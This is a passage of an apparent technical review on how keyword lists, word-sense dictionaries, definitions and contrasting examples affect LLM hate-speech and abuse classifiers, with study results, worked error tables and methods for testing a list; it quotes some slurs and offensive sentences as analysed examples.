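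| Posts | Unsafe | Guidance | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.7% | Policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Random | 2.7% | Examples | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | Policy | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Similar to moderated posts | 34.6% | Examples | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

On both sets of posts, the examples made the model catch more unsafe posts and wrongly flag more safe ones. F1 rose slightly where unsafe posts were common and fell where they were rare. Based on the published rates, Gemma caught about 6 more unsafe posts among the random posts and wrongly flagged about 27 more safe ones.

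The model's threshold fell, but it also became better at telling unsafe posts from safe ones. By the formula above, d′ rose from about 2.4 to 3.0 on the random posts (which included only about 25 unsafe ones) and from about 2.2 to 2.8 on the others. F1 still fell on ordinary traffic because of the lower threshold. Gemini 3.5, a stronger model, barely changed with either kind of guidance.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried using the moderated posts most similar to the post under review as examples. This made most models much worse, because they flagged too many posts, often as "rude". One likely reason is that a harmless post now appeared beside harmful posts on the same subject, while the safe examples came from news organisations, universities and other official accounts. Keyword lists drawn only from harmful categories have the same weakness. With such a list, the model sees what a comment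 about religion shares with abusive comments on the subject, but gets no information about harmless ones.

### Models lean one way before they see a list

How a threshold change affects the results depends on the model's starting point, and models differ a great deal. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser (2025), in *LLM Sensitivity Challenges in Abusive Language Detection*, compared the number of texts that a model labels abusive with the number that really are:

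bias = (texts labelled abusive − texts actually abusive) / texts actually abusive

A bias of +100% means that the model flags twice as many texts as it should, but the figure doesn't show whether they are the right texts. Across four English datasets, the average bias was +139% for Llama 2-Chat 7B, +21% for GPT-3.5, −24% for Flan-T5 and −12% for OPT-IML. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made the first two overcautious, and that the other two flagged too little because they were trained on datasets in which most texts were harmless. All four models are old, but one test bears directly on prompts, because the researchers added a sentence about how common each label was.

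| Information in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +21% | +139% |
| The training data's percentages | +34% | +82% |
| "Abusive" is the rarer label, stated in words | −37% | −9% |
| Half the texts are abusive (untrue) | +117% | +150% |

The sentence was the same for every comment in a dataset, so it contained no information about which ones were abusive. It still changed how many texts the models flagged, sometimes drastically. The worded version brought Llama 2's average bias closest to zero, meaning that it flagged about the right number of texts on average, but lowered its macro-F1 from 65.1 to 63.8. That average included a bias of +94% on one dataset and −67% on another.

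Later small models have the same kinds of bias. In Ghorbanpour and Fraser's tests, Llama 3 8B flagged 71% of posts in a dataset where 38% were hateful. On the Wikipedia comments it flagged 37%, more than three times the true share, even though its instructions were to answer "no" when unsure. *Safety-Flag* found opposite tendencies in two models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, whereas OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. A list that lowered the threshold for flagging might help OLMo-2, but it could change little for Llama 3.1, which already flags most harmful and harmless items. GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, also had a higher miss rate (19%) than false positive rate (10%).

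Prompt wording can also change how readily a model flags text. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) found that the form of the question affected how strongly older models over-flagged. Definitions can increase or reduce flagging. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports that adding a definition made Llama 3 flag more harmless text, while in Majumdar and colleagues' work, fuller policy text made models flag less.

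In *Safety-Flag*, rewording the instructions cut Llama 3.1's false positives on one set of harmless requests from 97% to 49%. Swapping the letters A and B between the two possible answers raised OLMo-2's false positives on a set of moral judgements from 3% to 73% and cut its misses from 80% to 2%. Neither change gave the model any new information about the texts. Adding a keyword list also changes the prompt's wording and length, so some of its apparent effect may come from those changes rather than from the listed words.

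## Does explaining what each word can mean prevent the errors?

Unlike a bare keyword list, a sense-labelled entry explains what a word means when it is abusive and what it means when it isn't. An invented entry might read:

> Snowflake. Abusive: mocks someone as weak or too easily offended. Harmless: a flake of snow, or a decoration shaped like one.

Explaining what each word can mean should help a model recognize the insult in "Typical snowflake, crying again" and the literal meaning in "She sewed a snowflake on the sleeve". In the best-documented test, a dictionary of such explanations helped classifiers catch more hate speech, but it didn't reduce their false positives because the system's design made that impossible. In another study, general definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use helped some models and made others perform worse.

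Sense-labelled entries are most useful for words with more than one meaning. "Mosque" means the same thing in a hateful comment as in a harmless one, and so do most of the topic words on PromptGuard's Bengali lists. The words for "broker" and "brother-in-law" are better candidates for sense labels because they are also used as insults.

### Looking up the word before judging it

*Explain the Flag*, by Liartis, Kaldeli and colleagues, describes a system that checks English, French and Greek tweets for hate speech. The team began with terms that Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, marks as derogatory, offensive or vulgar. They then removed terms that don't demean a particular group. They did this by hand for Greek and used Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, for English and French. Claude also merged each term's definitions into a short description. The finished dictionaries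 have 3,904 English, 1,644 French and 288 Greek entries.

The entry for "bitch", for example, explains that the word demeans women and implies weakness when applied to men. It adds that the word can mean a female dog, and that close friends and some LGBTQ+ communities use it affectionately. It lists gender and sexual orientation as the characteristics the word targets.

The system processes a tweet in five steps:

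1. A program reduces each word to its dictionary form, so that "sisters" matches "sister", and looks for terms from the dictionary. If several terms match the same words, it keeps the longest.
2. For each match, a language model receives the tweet, the term and its description. It first decides which meaning the tweet uses, without judging whether the tweet is hateful. If the meaning is very hard to determine, the prompt tells it to rely on the harmless ones.
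3. The model considers both a hateful and a neutral reading, gives a verdict on the term and explains it.
4. In a separate request, the model judges the whole tweet without the dictionary. This prompt contains a definition of hate speech and a list of characteristics such as religion and disability.
5. The system flags the tweet if either request returns a verdict of hate speech. If both do, the model merges the two explanations.

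With the first version of the dictionary prompt, the model tended to flag every occurrence of a term, even when the tweet used a harmless meaning. The researchers then added the step-by-step reasoning, which they say "seemed to improve results". The paper implies that the first version already included the descriptions. If so, the model needed an instruction to choose between the meanings as well as the meanings themselves. With both prompts, the model also flagged quotations, including news headlines, until the researchers told it not to. They made these changes after looking at small samples and don't report error counts before and after.

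### What did the dictionary add?

The test used 1,600 tweets: 600 in English, 400 in French and 600 in Greek. Three people from a group of 18 judged each tweet, and all 18 work with organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety. The table uses the majority labels to compare the full system's judgements with those of the model without the dictionary. "Llama-based" refers to two small open models with 8 billion parameters, one for Greek and one for English and French.

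| Language and model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Claude | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.89 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| English, Llama-based | 0.87 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.82 |
| French, Claude | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.86 → 0.91 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| French, Llama-based | 0.93 → 0.92 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.81 |
| Greek, Claude | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.83 |
| Greek, Llama-based | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.86 | 0.80 → 0.84 |

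F1 rose in five of the six comparisons, and all of the improvement came from recall. Recall couldn't have fallen, because the full system flags everything the model flags without the dictionary and sometimes more, but the size of the gain is still informative. Given that about half the English tweets were hateful, the dictionary helped Claude catch roughly 39 more hateful tweets and added about 6 false positives. With the dictionary, the Llama-based model caught about 12 more hateful English tweets but wrongly flagged about 19 more harmless ones.

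Some of these gains reflect a better ability to separate hateful from harmless tweets (discrimination, or d′), not just a lower threshold for flagging. Based on estimates from the published figures, d′ rose by about 0.4 for Claude in English and 0.3 for the Llama-based model in French, but fell by about 0.1 for the Llama-based model in English.

The rule for combining the two verdicts also prevents the dictionary from correcting the model's other false positives. Suppose the model, without the dictionary, wrongly flags "My *aderfi* lives in Patras". Even if the dictionary request correctly concludes that the Greek word means "sister" here, the system still flags the tweet. Letting a harmless meaning overrule the other verdict would fix this case, but the system could then miss abusive tweets, such as one that uses *aderfi* to mean "sister" and also attacks someone's religion.

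Used alone, the dictionary part had precision of 0.81 to 1.00 and recall of 0.29 to 0.36. The high precision suggests that the model rejects many harmless matches, but the paper doesn't report how often the matched terms were harmless or how many of those cases the model rejected. It also doesn't test a bare word list, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the descriptions.

The two prompts differ in other ways too. The prompt without the dictionary tells the model to ignore slurs unless they target a person or group because of identity. The researchers' definition is broader, and covers a friend saying "don't be such a sissy". They collected new labels to match that definition, so the narrower prompt would miss some tweets they wanted to flag. The dictionary request also gives the system a second chance to flag a tweet, after more detailed reasoning. The researchers tried asking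 the model to look for derogatory terms without the dictionary. They report that this helped slightly but didn't match the full system, and give no figures.

The benefit also depends on how disputed tweets are labeled. The researchers repeated the scoring with these tweets labeled harmless, which cut the share of English tweets labeled hateful from 50% to 27%. With those labels, the dictionary lowered F1 by 0.02 for both models in English and in Greek. It still raised F1 in French, where the annotators had agreed most often.

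Liartis and colleagues argue that average scores understate the dictionary's value, because large models already recognize common slurs and the dictionary helps more with rare or new ones. This is plausible, and the largest gain went to a small model working in French. But they don't report separate results for rare terms.

### Do general definitions help with reclaimed slurs?

Chance and Chang tested a harder problem, reclaimed slurs, where the right reading often depends on who is speaking. They used 300 posts, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word (a homophobic slur) and the b-word ("bitch"). At least five people from the relevant communities judged each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. By majority vote, they labeled about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

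The study covered four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective API for comparison. All are small or old by late 2026 standards.

Agreement with the community labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. It was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every score was below zero except Llama 3's, which was 0.04. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and almost every derogatory one. Its developers designed it mainly to check requests to chatbots, so this result is better evidence that it is unsuitable for labeling these posts than that it does its intended job badly.

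The researchers then gave six of the systems definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. They couldn't do this with WildGuard and LlamaGuard 3, which have fixed policies. The F1 score for detecting reclaimed use rose for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma. It fell for Llama 3 and WildChat, whose changed answers were wrong more often than right.

Besides adding definitions, the new prompt for the text-generating models told them to assume that the author was a member of the group, as the annotators had done. The original prompt didn't mention the author. Dorn and colleagues found that this assumption can reverse people's judgement of a slur, so some of the gain may come from giving the models the same assumption as the annotators. The new prompt also described the model as an expert in sociolinguistics instead of a content moderation assistant.

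It also defined eight contexts in which a slur might appear, such as a quotation, a reply to abuse or a discussion of the word itself. Four of the five models that tried to name the context became more accurate, but the best of them was right only 41% of the time. WildChat's accuracy fell from 28% to 5%, which is worse than guessing, because it started using only three of the eight answers.

Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it. Part of their evidence is that the models' explanations began to repeat words from the prompt. For instance, "reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic words in explanations of derogatory verdicts. But a model that correctly writes "this use is not reclamatory" adds to that word's count too. The researchers make the same point about "positive", which often appeared in explanations saying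 that a post showed no positive intent. The mixed changes in F1 are better evidence that these definitions didn't reliably improve the models' judgement.

### Was ShieldGemma's change uniform?

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. When the researchers added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64. They attribute the gain to a "uniform" drop in the probabilities, with no improvement in telling reclaimed uses from abusive ones.

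Their own figures don't fit that description well. On average, the probability of a violation fell more for reclaimed posts (0.13) than for derogatory ones (0.06), as it should. The results also vary by slur.

| Posts | Average fall, reclaimed | Average fall, derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| N-word | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| B-word | 0.02 | 0.05 |

For the n-word, probabilities fell by nearly the same amount for reclaimed and derogatory posts, and for the b-word the difference was slightly in the wrong direction, so the selective effect must come mainly from the f-word. If each slur had the same mix of reclaimed and derogatory posts, f-word probabilities would have fallen by about 0.22 for reclaimed posts and hardly at all for derogatory ones.

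However, the unequal falls could occur even if ShieldGemma became no better at telling the two uses apart. Halving the odds of a violation lowers a probability of 60% to 43%, but lowers one of 95% only to 90%. If derogatory posts had more extreme scores to begin with, the same change in odds for every post could produce the unequal averages. ShieldGemma would have improved if derogatory posts ranked above reclaimed ones more often after the change, which can't be determined from the average falls.

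Chance and Chang's claim that ShieldGemma improved largely by flagging less is better supported. Most of the test posts were reclaimed uses, and ShieldGemma had been flagging too many of them, so lower probabilities would raise F1 even if the model got no better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. A program that called every post reclaimed would have an F1 of 0.74 on this test, well above ShieldGemma's improved score. Chance and Chang also warn that the amended policy could let more derogatory posts through.

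### Why might the two studies differ?

The results conflict less than they seem to. The dictionary could only add flags, and it mainly improved recall. The definitions of reclaimed use were meant to help models recognise harmless posts, which is the harder test of whether an explanation prevents false positives. Some systems partly succeeded, and others got worse.

The two studies also explained the words differently. A dictionary entry describes one term that the program has already found in the tweet, and the model has to choose a meaning before giving a verdict. Chance and Chang used the same general definitions for all three slurs and asked for the verdict before the reasoning. The early failure of the dictionary prompt suggests that this order matters, although neither study tested it separately.

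The most important difference between the two studies is probably the task. The sentence usually shows which dictionary meaning of a word applies, but with a reclaimed slur the model may also need information about the author. Neither study provided that information, but only some of the tweets in the dictionary study would have required it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 may also have been better at following detailed instructions than most of the models in the other study. The small Llama-based models had mixed results in both.

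### Definitions compared with contrasting examples

Other research also suggests that the effects of definitions depend heavily on the model. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* tested three small or old models on HateCheck. Supplying HateCheck's own definition lowered Llama 3's macro-F1 from 84.8 to 76.7 and raised Flan-T5's from 72.2 to 76.0.

Specific exceptions did help with specific errors. Without a definition, a third model, Mistral, was wrong about 35% of the harmless sentences that most resemble hate speech. With a definition stating that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, the figure fell to 23%. But Mistral also missed more hate speech, with error rates of about 29% in two difficult groups, up from 21% and 19%. (The paper's table gives identical figures for those two groups, so one of them may be a misprint.)

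Bunovska's bachelor's thesis, *The Alignment of Large Language Models’ Responses to Subjective Variations* (2026), compared six definitions from laws, platform policies and academic work. She relabelled an extended version of HateCheck to match each definition, so that a model wouldn't lose points for following its instructions. In tests of two models with about 3 billion parameters each, definitions lowered the false positive rate in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 15 percentage points. The exception was Meta's long policy, which raised the false positive rate of Qwen2.5-3B from 66% to 70%. Length may be the reason, but the policy also differed from the others in content. No definition raised F1 by 0.05 or more.

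Examples can work better than definitions when they show both sides of a distinction. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), another bachelor's thesis, tested definitions and labelled examples on three small models. In the most successful method, a program chose as examples the four hateful and four harmless sentences in HateCheck most similar to the one being classified. For "I hate women", the closest were "I despise women" and "Let me be clear: I don't hate women". The table gives macro-F1 scores, and "definition" means HateCheck's definition of hate speech.

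| Prompt | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition or examples | 75.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| Definition only | 82.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| Random examples only | 77.8 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Similar examples only | 87.7 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Definition and similar examples | 84.1 | 91.0 | 93.3 |

The definition helped only Gemma, and only when the prompt had no examples. Similar examples helped all three models. Adding the definition to those examples made no significant difference for Qwen and lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma. In the best set-up, Llama wrongly flagged 7.9% of harmless sentences, compared with an average of 32.4% across all the models and prompts.

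These gains are almost certainly larger than a platform would see. Most HateCheck sentences are filled-in templates, so the closest example may be the same sentence with a different group's name, a problem Bateni acknowledges. In Majumdar and colleagues' tests on real posts, similar examples made most models worse, but only the harmful examples were close matches. Bateni's method supplied close matches that were harmful and close matches that were harmless, which is probably a large part of why it worked.

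The results in the thesis also support the distinction between ambiguous words and reclaimed slurs. Averaged over all models and prompts, accuracy was 86% on harmless words that look like slurs and 64% on reclaimed slurs.

The equivalent for a keyword list would be to give one abusive and one harmless example of each ambiguous word. "Mad" could come with "You're mad, go away" and "I'm mad about cricket". Paired examples also work for words with only one meaning, such as "mosque", where sense labels help little.

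### Glossaries of coded terms

Explanations should be most useful for coded terms, which people choose because they look harmless. *Decoding Islamophobic Discourse* (2025) studies such terms on extremist platforms and gives examples of "abdul", which is also a common first name, in both coded and ordinary use. Listing "abdul" without explaining both uses could lead a classifier to treat people's names as evidence of hate. The study also lists insulting respellings of "Islam" and "Muslim". These have no ordinary meaning, so a bare list may be enough for them, except when someone quotes or discusses the term.

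The study recommends that platforms add these terms to their moderation systems. That is reasonable for finding posts to examine, but a platform would still need to check how adding "abdul" affects the way its system classifies harmless posts.

A glossary can also explain how people disguise words. *Cracking the Code* (2025) sorts coded hate speech into types and defines each one. One type is abbreviation, such as "txl", the initials of the romanised Chinese word for "homosexual". Chinese users also replace sensitive characters with others that sound the same. A description of these methods might help a model recognise a disguise that isn't in the glossary yet, but it wouldn't show whether the post is hateful. In the study's "txl" example, the hostility comes from the claim that homosexuality is a social issue that someone should deal with.

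Published advice for gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI's policy-following classifier, also favours explanations over bare lists. LM Studio makes software for running models locally, and a policy template in its guide, *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard*, begins with a "Key Terms" section that defines each term. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of independent notes, recommends short definitions, separate sections for content that violates the policy and content that doesn't, and four to six brief examples, including borderline cases with both labels. This advice fits the experiments on contrasting examples, but it isn't evidence that the format works better.

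According to OpenAI's information page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model's reasoning can help developers find mistakes. When a keyword is ambiguous, the reasoning may show whether the model chose the wrong meaning or chose the right one and then misapplied the policy. Developers would then know whether to improve the keyword's entry or clarify the rule.

### Keeping the entries accurate

A dictionary of meanings goes out of date as people use words in new ways. *HALTT*, the paper on changes in hateful vocabulary, focuses on words that gained a derogatory meaning while keeping an ordinary one, such as "curry", "ratchet" and "snowflake". Adding such a word to a list without definitions would catch the derogatory use but could also flag the ordinary one. The paper cites 2020 research in which the macro-F1 of hate-speech classifiers dropped by more than 10–15% on posts written long after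 their training data.

Reclaimed uses of derogatory words are easy to miss. Liartis and colleagues found that Wiktionary was sometimes slow to record these uses, so some of their generated descriptions treated them as derogatory. They corrected the descriptions where they could and told the model to be careful with reclaimed language. An outdated entry may be worse than no entry, because it gives the model an apparently authoritative reason to flag a harmless post.

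Language models can help write entries, but people still need to check them. Two legal experts reviewed all the Greek entries in *Explain the Flag* and a 10% sample of the others, and found more than 90% satisfactory. If the sample was representative, up to about 390 of the English entries may still need correcting, although most problems the experts found were minor.

Asking a model to choose the words is less reliable. *HALTT* asked two versions of Gemini 3 to pick out, from 522 candidates, words whose meaning had become hateful or stopped being hateful. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their choices, and runs of different models shared about 5%. *HALTT* combined ten runs from each model, kept the 23 words that both had found, and then removed four by hand, including "troll" and "yahoo". A developer who asks a model once for "words that have become slurs" will probably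 get a different list the next time.

More detail doesn't always make an entry better. At an earlier stage, *HALTT* used a small model to filter 2,503 words, keeping those the model judged to have both an offensive and a harmless meaning. The model kept 522 words when given only definitions, but 2,427 when also given quotations from Wiktionary and two worked examples, which made the filter almost useless. *HALTT* attributes this to the quotations, which seemed to draw the model's attention away from the definitions. The worked examples were added at the same time, so they may also have contributed.

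A full dictionary can also be far too long to send with every tweet. The sample entry for "bitch" is about 130 words, and if all 3,904 English entries were that long, the dictionary would contain about half a million words. Searching each tweet for dictionary terms first means the model receives only the entries for words that appear in it. Unlike a fixed list, this method doesn't show the model dozens of unrelated hateful words.

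The drawback is that the model receives an entry only if the program finds a match. Liartis and colleagues suggest that their dictionary makes the system more robust against deliberately disguised words, but their matching program looks for dictionary forms of known terms. It would miss a new respelling until someone added it, and until then the model would have to recognise the word without help.

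## How should a keyword list be tested?

A moderation team can test a list by running the same labelled texts through three versions of its prompt: one with the list, one without it, and one with a list of unrelated words as a placebo. The team should count errors separately for texts that contain a listed word and texts that don't, because a gain in one group can hide a loss in the other.

### Three versions of the prompt

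A placebo keyword list for "abusive" might read "Words often found in abusive comments: kettle, ladder, cloud, pencil, harbour". It has the same number of words as the real list, the words are of similar length, and it appears in the same place in the prompt. The heading, the warning that the words are only hints, the definitions and the examples all stay the same.

Comparing the full prompt with the version without a list shows whether the whole addition helps. But those two prompts also differ in length and instructions, as in PromptGuard's ablation. Comparing the keyword list with the placebo list isolates the effect of the words. If both lists raise the score equally, the gain came from the extra instructions or length. The placebo is an imperfect control because a capable model may ignore an obviously irrelevant list, so it makes sense to try two or three.

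Models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Running one version twice shows how many decisions change between identical runs, and adding the list has to change more decisions than that to show an effect.

The statistical analysis can follow *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), a study of document classification. The study tested three prompts on the same documents in the same order, used Cochran's Q test to check whether their results differed, and then compared the prompts in pairs with the McNemar test.

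### Four groups of texts

This invented example uses 2,000 texts, 500 in each group.

| Group | Flagged with placebo | Flagged with list |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with a listed word | 380 | 440 |
| Harmful, without one | 330 | 320 |
| Harmless, with a listed word | 50 | 80 |
| Harmless, without one | 10 | 10 |

Overall accuracy rises only slightly, from 82.5% to 83.5%. The list helps catch 60 more harmful texts (first row), as intended, but 30 more people had a harmless post flagged for using a listed word (third row).

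The second row shows whether the model now treats the absence of listed words as a sign that a text is harmless. Here the model misses 10 more harmful texts. If flagging had gone up in this row and the fourth, the list would have lowered the model's threshold for flagging any text, or its effect would have spread to related words that aren't on it.

A team with several categories needs a table like this for each. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) tested moderation criteria one at a time and found that models with strong overall scores did not perform equally well on every criterion. A model could give the same answer whatever the criterion and still get a plausible overall score.

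### Real proportions

The test uses four groups of equal size, but their sizes differ greatly on a platform. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. GPT-5.1 reached high recall on these tweets only with very low precision. At this base rate, if a classifier catches 80% of hateful texts and flags only 2% of harmless ones, only about 10% of the texts it flags are hateful.

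Tonneau and colleagues also looked at the tweets that the best older classifiers wrongly rated as most hateful. Most of these tweets used profane or aggressive language without attacking a protected group, so they are likely to contain words from a list of insults.

A random sample alone is also not enough, since 10,000 tweets would include only about 29 hateful ones. The team can use the balanced set to measure how the list affects each group and a random sample to estimate how common each group is. Suppose 10,000 real posts include 60 harmful ones with a listed word, 40 harmful ones without, and 500 harmless ones with a listed word. At the rates in the table, using the list would catch about 6 more harmful posts and wrongly flag 30 more harmless ones.

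The team shouldn't rely on the list to find harmful texts, because it would then collect almost none that lack the listed words. User reports and moderators' past decisions are better sources. To find harmless uses of the listed words, the team can search ordinary posts for them and have people label the results.

### Scoring each word

The team can use the same results to find which words cause errors. For each word, it counts how many decisions the list corrected and how many it made wrong, compared with the placebo, in texts containing that word. The table breaks down the example's 60 extra catches and 30 extra false positives by word, assuming that each text contains one listed word and that every change was a new flag. The last two columns convert the counts to the real mix of posts.

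| Word | Corrected | Spoiled | Extra harmful posts caught, per 10,000 | Extra false positives, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worthless | 25 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 |
| liar | 18 | 6 | 2.2 | 6 |
| thief | 9 | 5 | 1.1 | 5 |
| shame | 5 | 7 | 0.6 | 7 |
| mad | 3 | 11 | 0.4 | 11 |

"Shame" and "mad" cause more errors than they correct even on the balanced set, so they should be removed. "Worthless" should stay. "Liar" corrects three decisions for each one it makes wrong on the balanced set, but on real traffic it adds almost three false positives for each harmful post it catches. Whether to keep it depends on how much harm a false positive does compared with a missed harmful post.

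Differences between small counts can easily arise by chance. If "thief" made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 5 would still occur about 42% of the time. A sensible default is to leave a word out until there is evidence that it helps, since each entry can mislead the model and a shorter list takes no extra work.

When a text contains two listed words, the team can't tell from the counts which one changed the decision. It can rerun those texts with one of the two words removed from the list. It should also test the shortened list on new texts. Some words will have looked good or bad by luck, so a list will nearly always do better on the texts the team used to prune it.

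### How many texts are enough?

The number depends on how many decisions the list changes and how evenly those changes split between corrections and new errors. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about videos, gives a formula for the smallest difference that a paired test will usually detect. Rearranged to give the number of texts n, it becomes:

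n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (share corrected + share spoiled) / (share corrected − share spoiled)²

The 1.960 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. If the list corrects 6% of decisions and spoils 4%:

n = 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,960

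| Corrected | Spoiled | Net gain | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4% | 4 points | 590 |
| 4% | 2% | 2 points | 1,180 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | 1,960 |
| 11% | 9% | 2 points | 3,930 |
| 6% | 5% | 1 point | 8,640 |

Detecting a net gain half as large takes roughly four times as many texts. PromptGuard's ablation used 174 comments. If 10% of decisions change, a test on that many comments can reliably detect only differences of about 6.7 points or more, nearly three times the gain PromptGuard reported.

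These figures assume that every version of the prompt judges the same texts, which takes fewer texts than giving each version its own. Across 40 comparisons of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that this paired design typically needed less than half as many items.

A team that wants a firm answer about one of the four groups needs enough texts in that group, whatever the overall total. It needs fewer texts when nearly all the changed decisions go from right to wrong, or nearly all go from wrong to right. If the list makes 6% of decisions on harmless texts with a listed word go from right to wrong and corrects none, about 130 such texts are enough by the same formula.

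When the only choice is whether to flag a text, the team can avoid most of the labelling by running both prompts on unlabelled posts and labelling only those where the verdicts differ, since the McNemar test uses only those. In the example, that is about 196 of the 1,960. With 50,000 ordinary posts, the team would label 500 if 1% of the verdicts differed. The people labelling shouldn't know which prompt flagged which post. This method compares the prompts but doesn't reveal harmful posts that both missed, so it can't replace a fully labelled set.

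### What can HateCheck add?

Ready-made test suites check for particular kinds of mistake. The best known is *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020). Its 29 kinds of case come from a review of earlier research and interviews with 21 people who deal with online hate at 16 charities and campaign groups. Eighteen of the kinds are hateful, such as threats, slurs and disguised spellings. The other eleven are harmless but closely resemble hateful text, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

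The suite has 3,728 short English sentences, 69% of them hateful. Its templates cover seven groups. Five people checked each sentence, and the researchers removed any where fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

The table shows some of the harmless cases that matter most for a keyword list. It gives Perspective API's accuracy in 2020 and the average accuracy of the three small models in Bateni's 2026 thesis across all the prompts tested.

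| Harmless case | Example | Sentences | Perspective API | Small models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity | "That's a great fucking idea." | 100 | 98% | 85% |
| Other meaning of a slur | "I had this queer feeling we were being watched." | 30 | 63% | 86% |
| Reclaimed slur | A friendly use of a slur | 81 | 28% | 64% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | 133 | 4% | 79% |
| Quoted hate | "Statements like 'Muslims are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 173 | 16% | 39% |
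| Abuse of an individual | "You make me sick." | 65 | 85% | 23% |

A team can run all three versions of its prompt on these sentences and see which rows change. For example, if the list lowers accuracy on quoted hate, it is probably making the model react to words that people quote in order to object to them.

The last row should be read differently because HateCheck labels "You make me sick" as harmless, since it attacks nobody for belonging to a group. A classifier with an "abusive" category may be correct to flag it, so a team has to relabel such sentences to fit its own rules. The issue also affects current models. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, all four 2026 models got the same 26 sentences wrong, and 24 of these were attacks on individuals or on targets outside the protected groups, including "You are human garbage."

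The suite also exposed weaknesses in these high-scoring models. MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate in order to condemn it. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Across matching templates, Hy4's miss rate for women was 8.3 percentage points above its average for the other six groups.

Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, did not reliably close that gap. It also led Hy4 to miss 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught without the definition, and its output gave the definition's omission of immigrants as the reason. A keyword list that names only some groups might cause similar misses, which is a good reason to test sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

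Röttger and colleagues warn that a good score on HateCheck shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness. HateCheck has no conversations or new slang, and its mix of cases isn't realistic. It also won't contain many of the words on a team's own list. The team can cover those words by writing a pair of sentences for each, one abusive and one harmless, such as "Shame on you, you useless woman" and "What a shame you missed the bus", and having native speakers check them.

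Two test suites for other languages leave out reclaimed slurs and the harmless meanings of slurs, which are among the cases where a listed word is most misleading. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, drops them because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026), which covers Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, also omits them. A team working in any of these languages has to write its own tests for both cases.

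### What do the errors cost?

Suppose a model gives a text a probability p of being harmful. Flagging the text risks a false positive, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false positive. Passing it risks a false negative, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a false negative. Flagging is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

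The threshold should be 1/6, or about 17%, if a missed threat does five times as much harm as a wrongly removed post, and 5/6, or about 83%, if the wrongful removal does five times as much harm.

The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, and often they aren't. In *Safety-Flag*'s tests, the average gap between a model's probabilities and the actual share of correct answers was about 0.13 for guard models and 0.21 for general-purpose ones. A safer method is to try several thresholds on labelled texts and choose the one whose errors do the least total harm. Standard benchmarks are little help because, according to *FlexGuard* (2026), they use fixed labels and don't test how a moderator performs when a platform becomes stricter or more lenient.

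Published error counts show how much the weight given to each kind of error matters. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) gave three models, all now old, the same short prompt and 5,080 YouTube comments, 26% of them harmful. The last three columns show the weighted total of errors, calculated from the published counts, with each false positive counted as 1.

| Model | False positives | False negatives | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 5 | Cost per 10,000 comments if a miss costs 5 and 1% are harmful |
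|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 143 | 212 | **355** | 1,203 | 457 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 354 | 167 | 521 | **1,189** | 998 |
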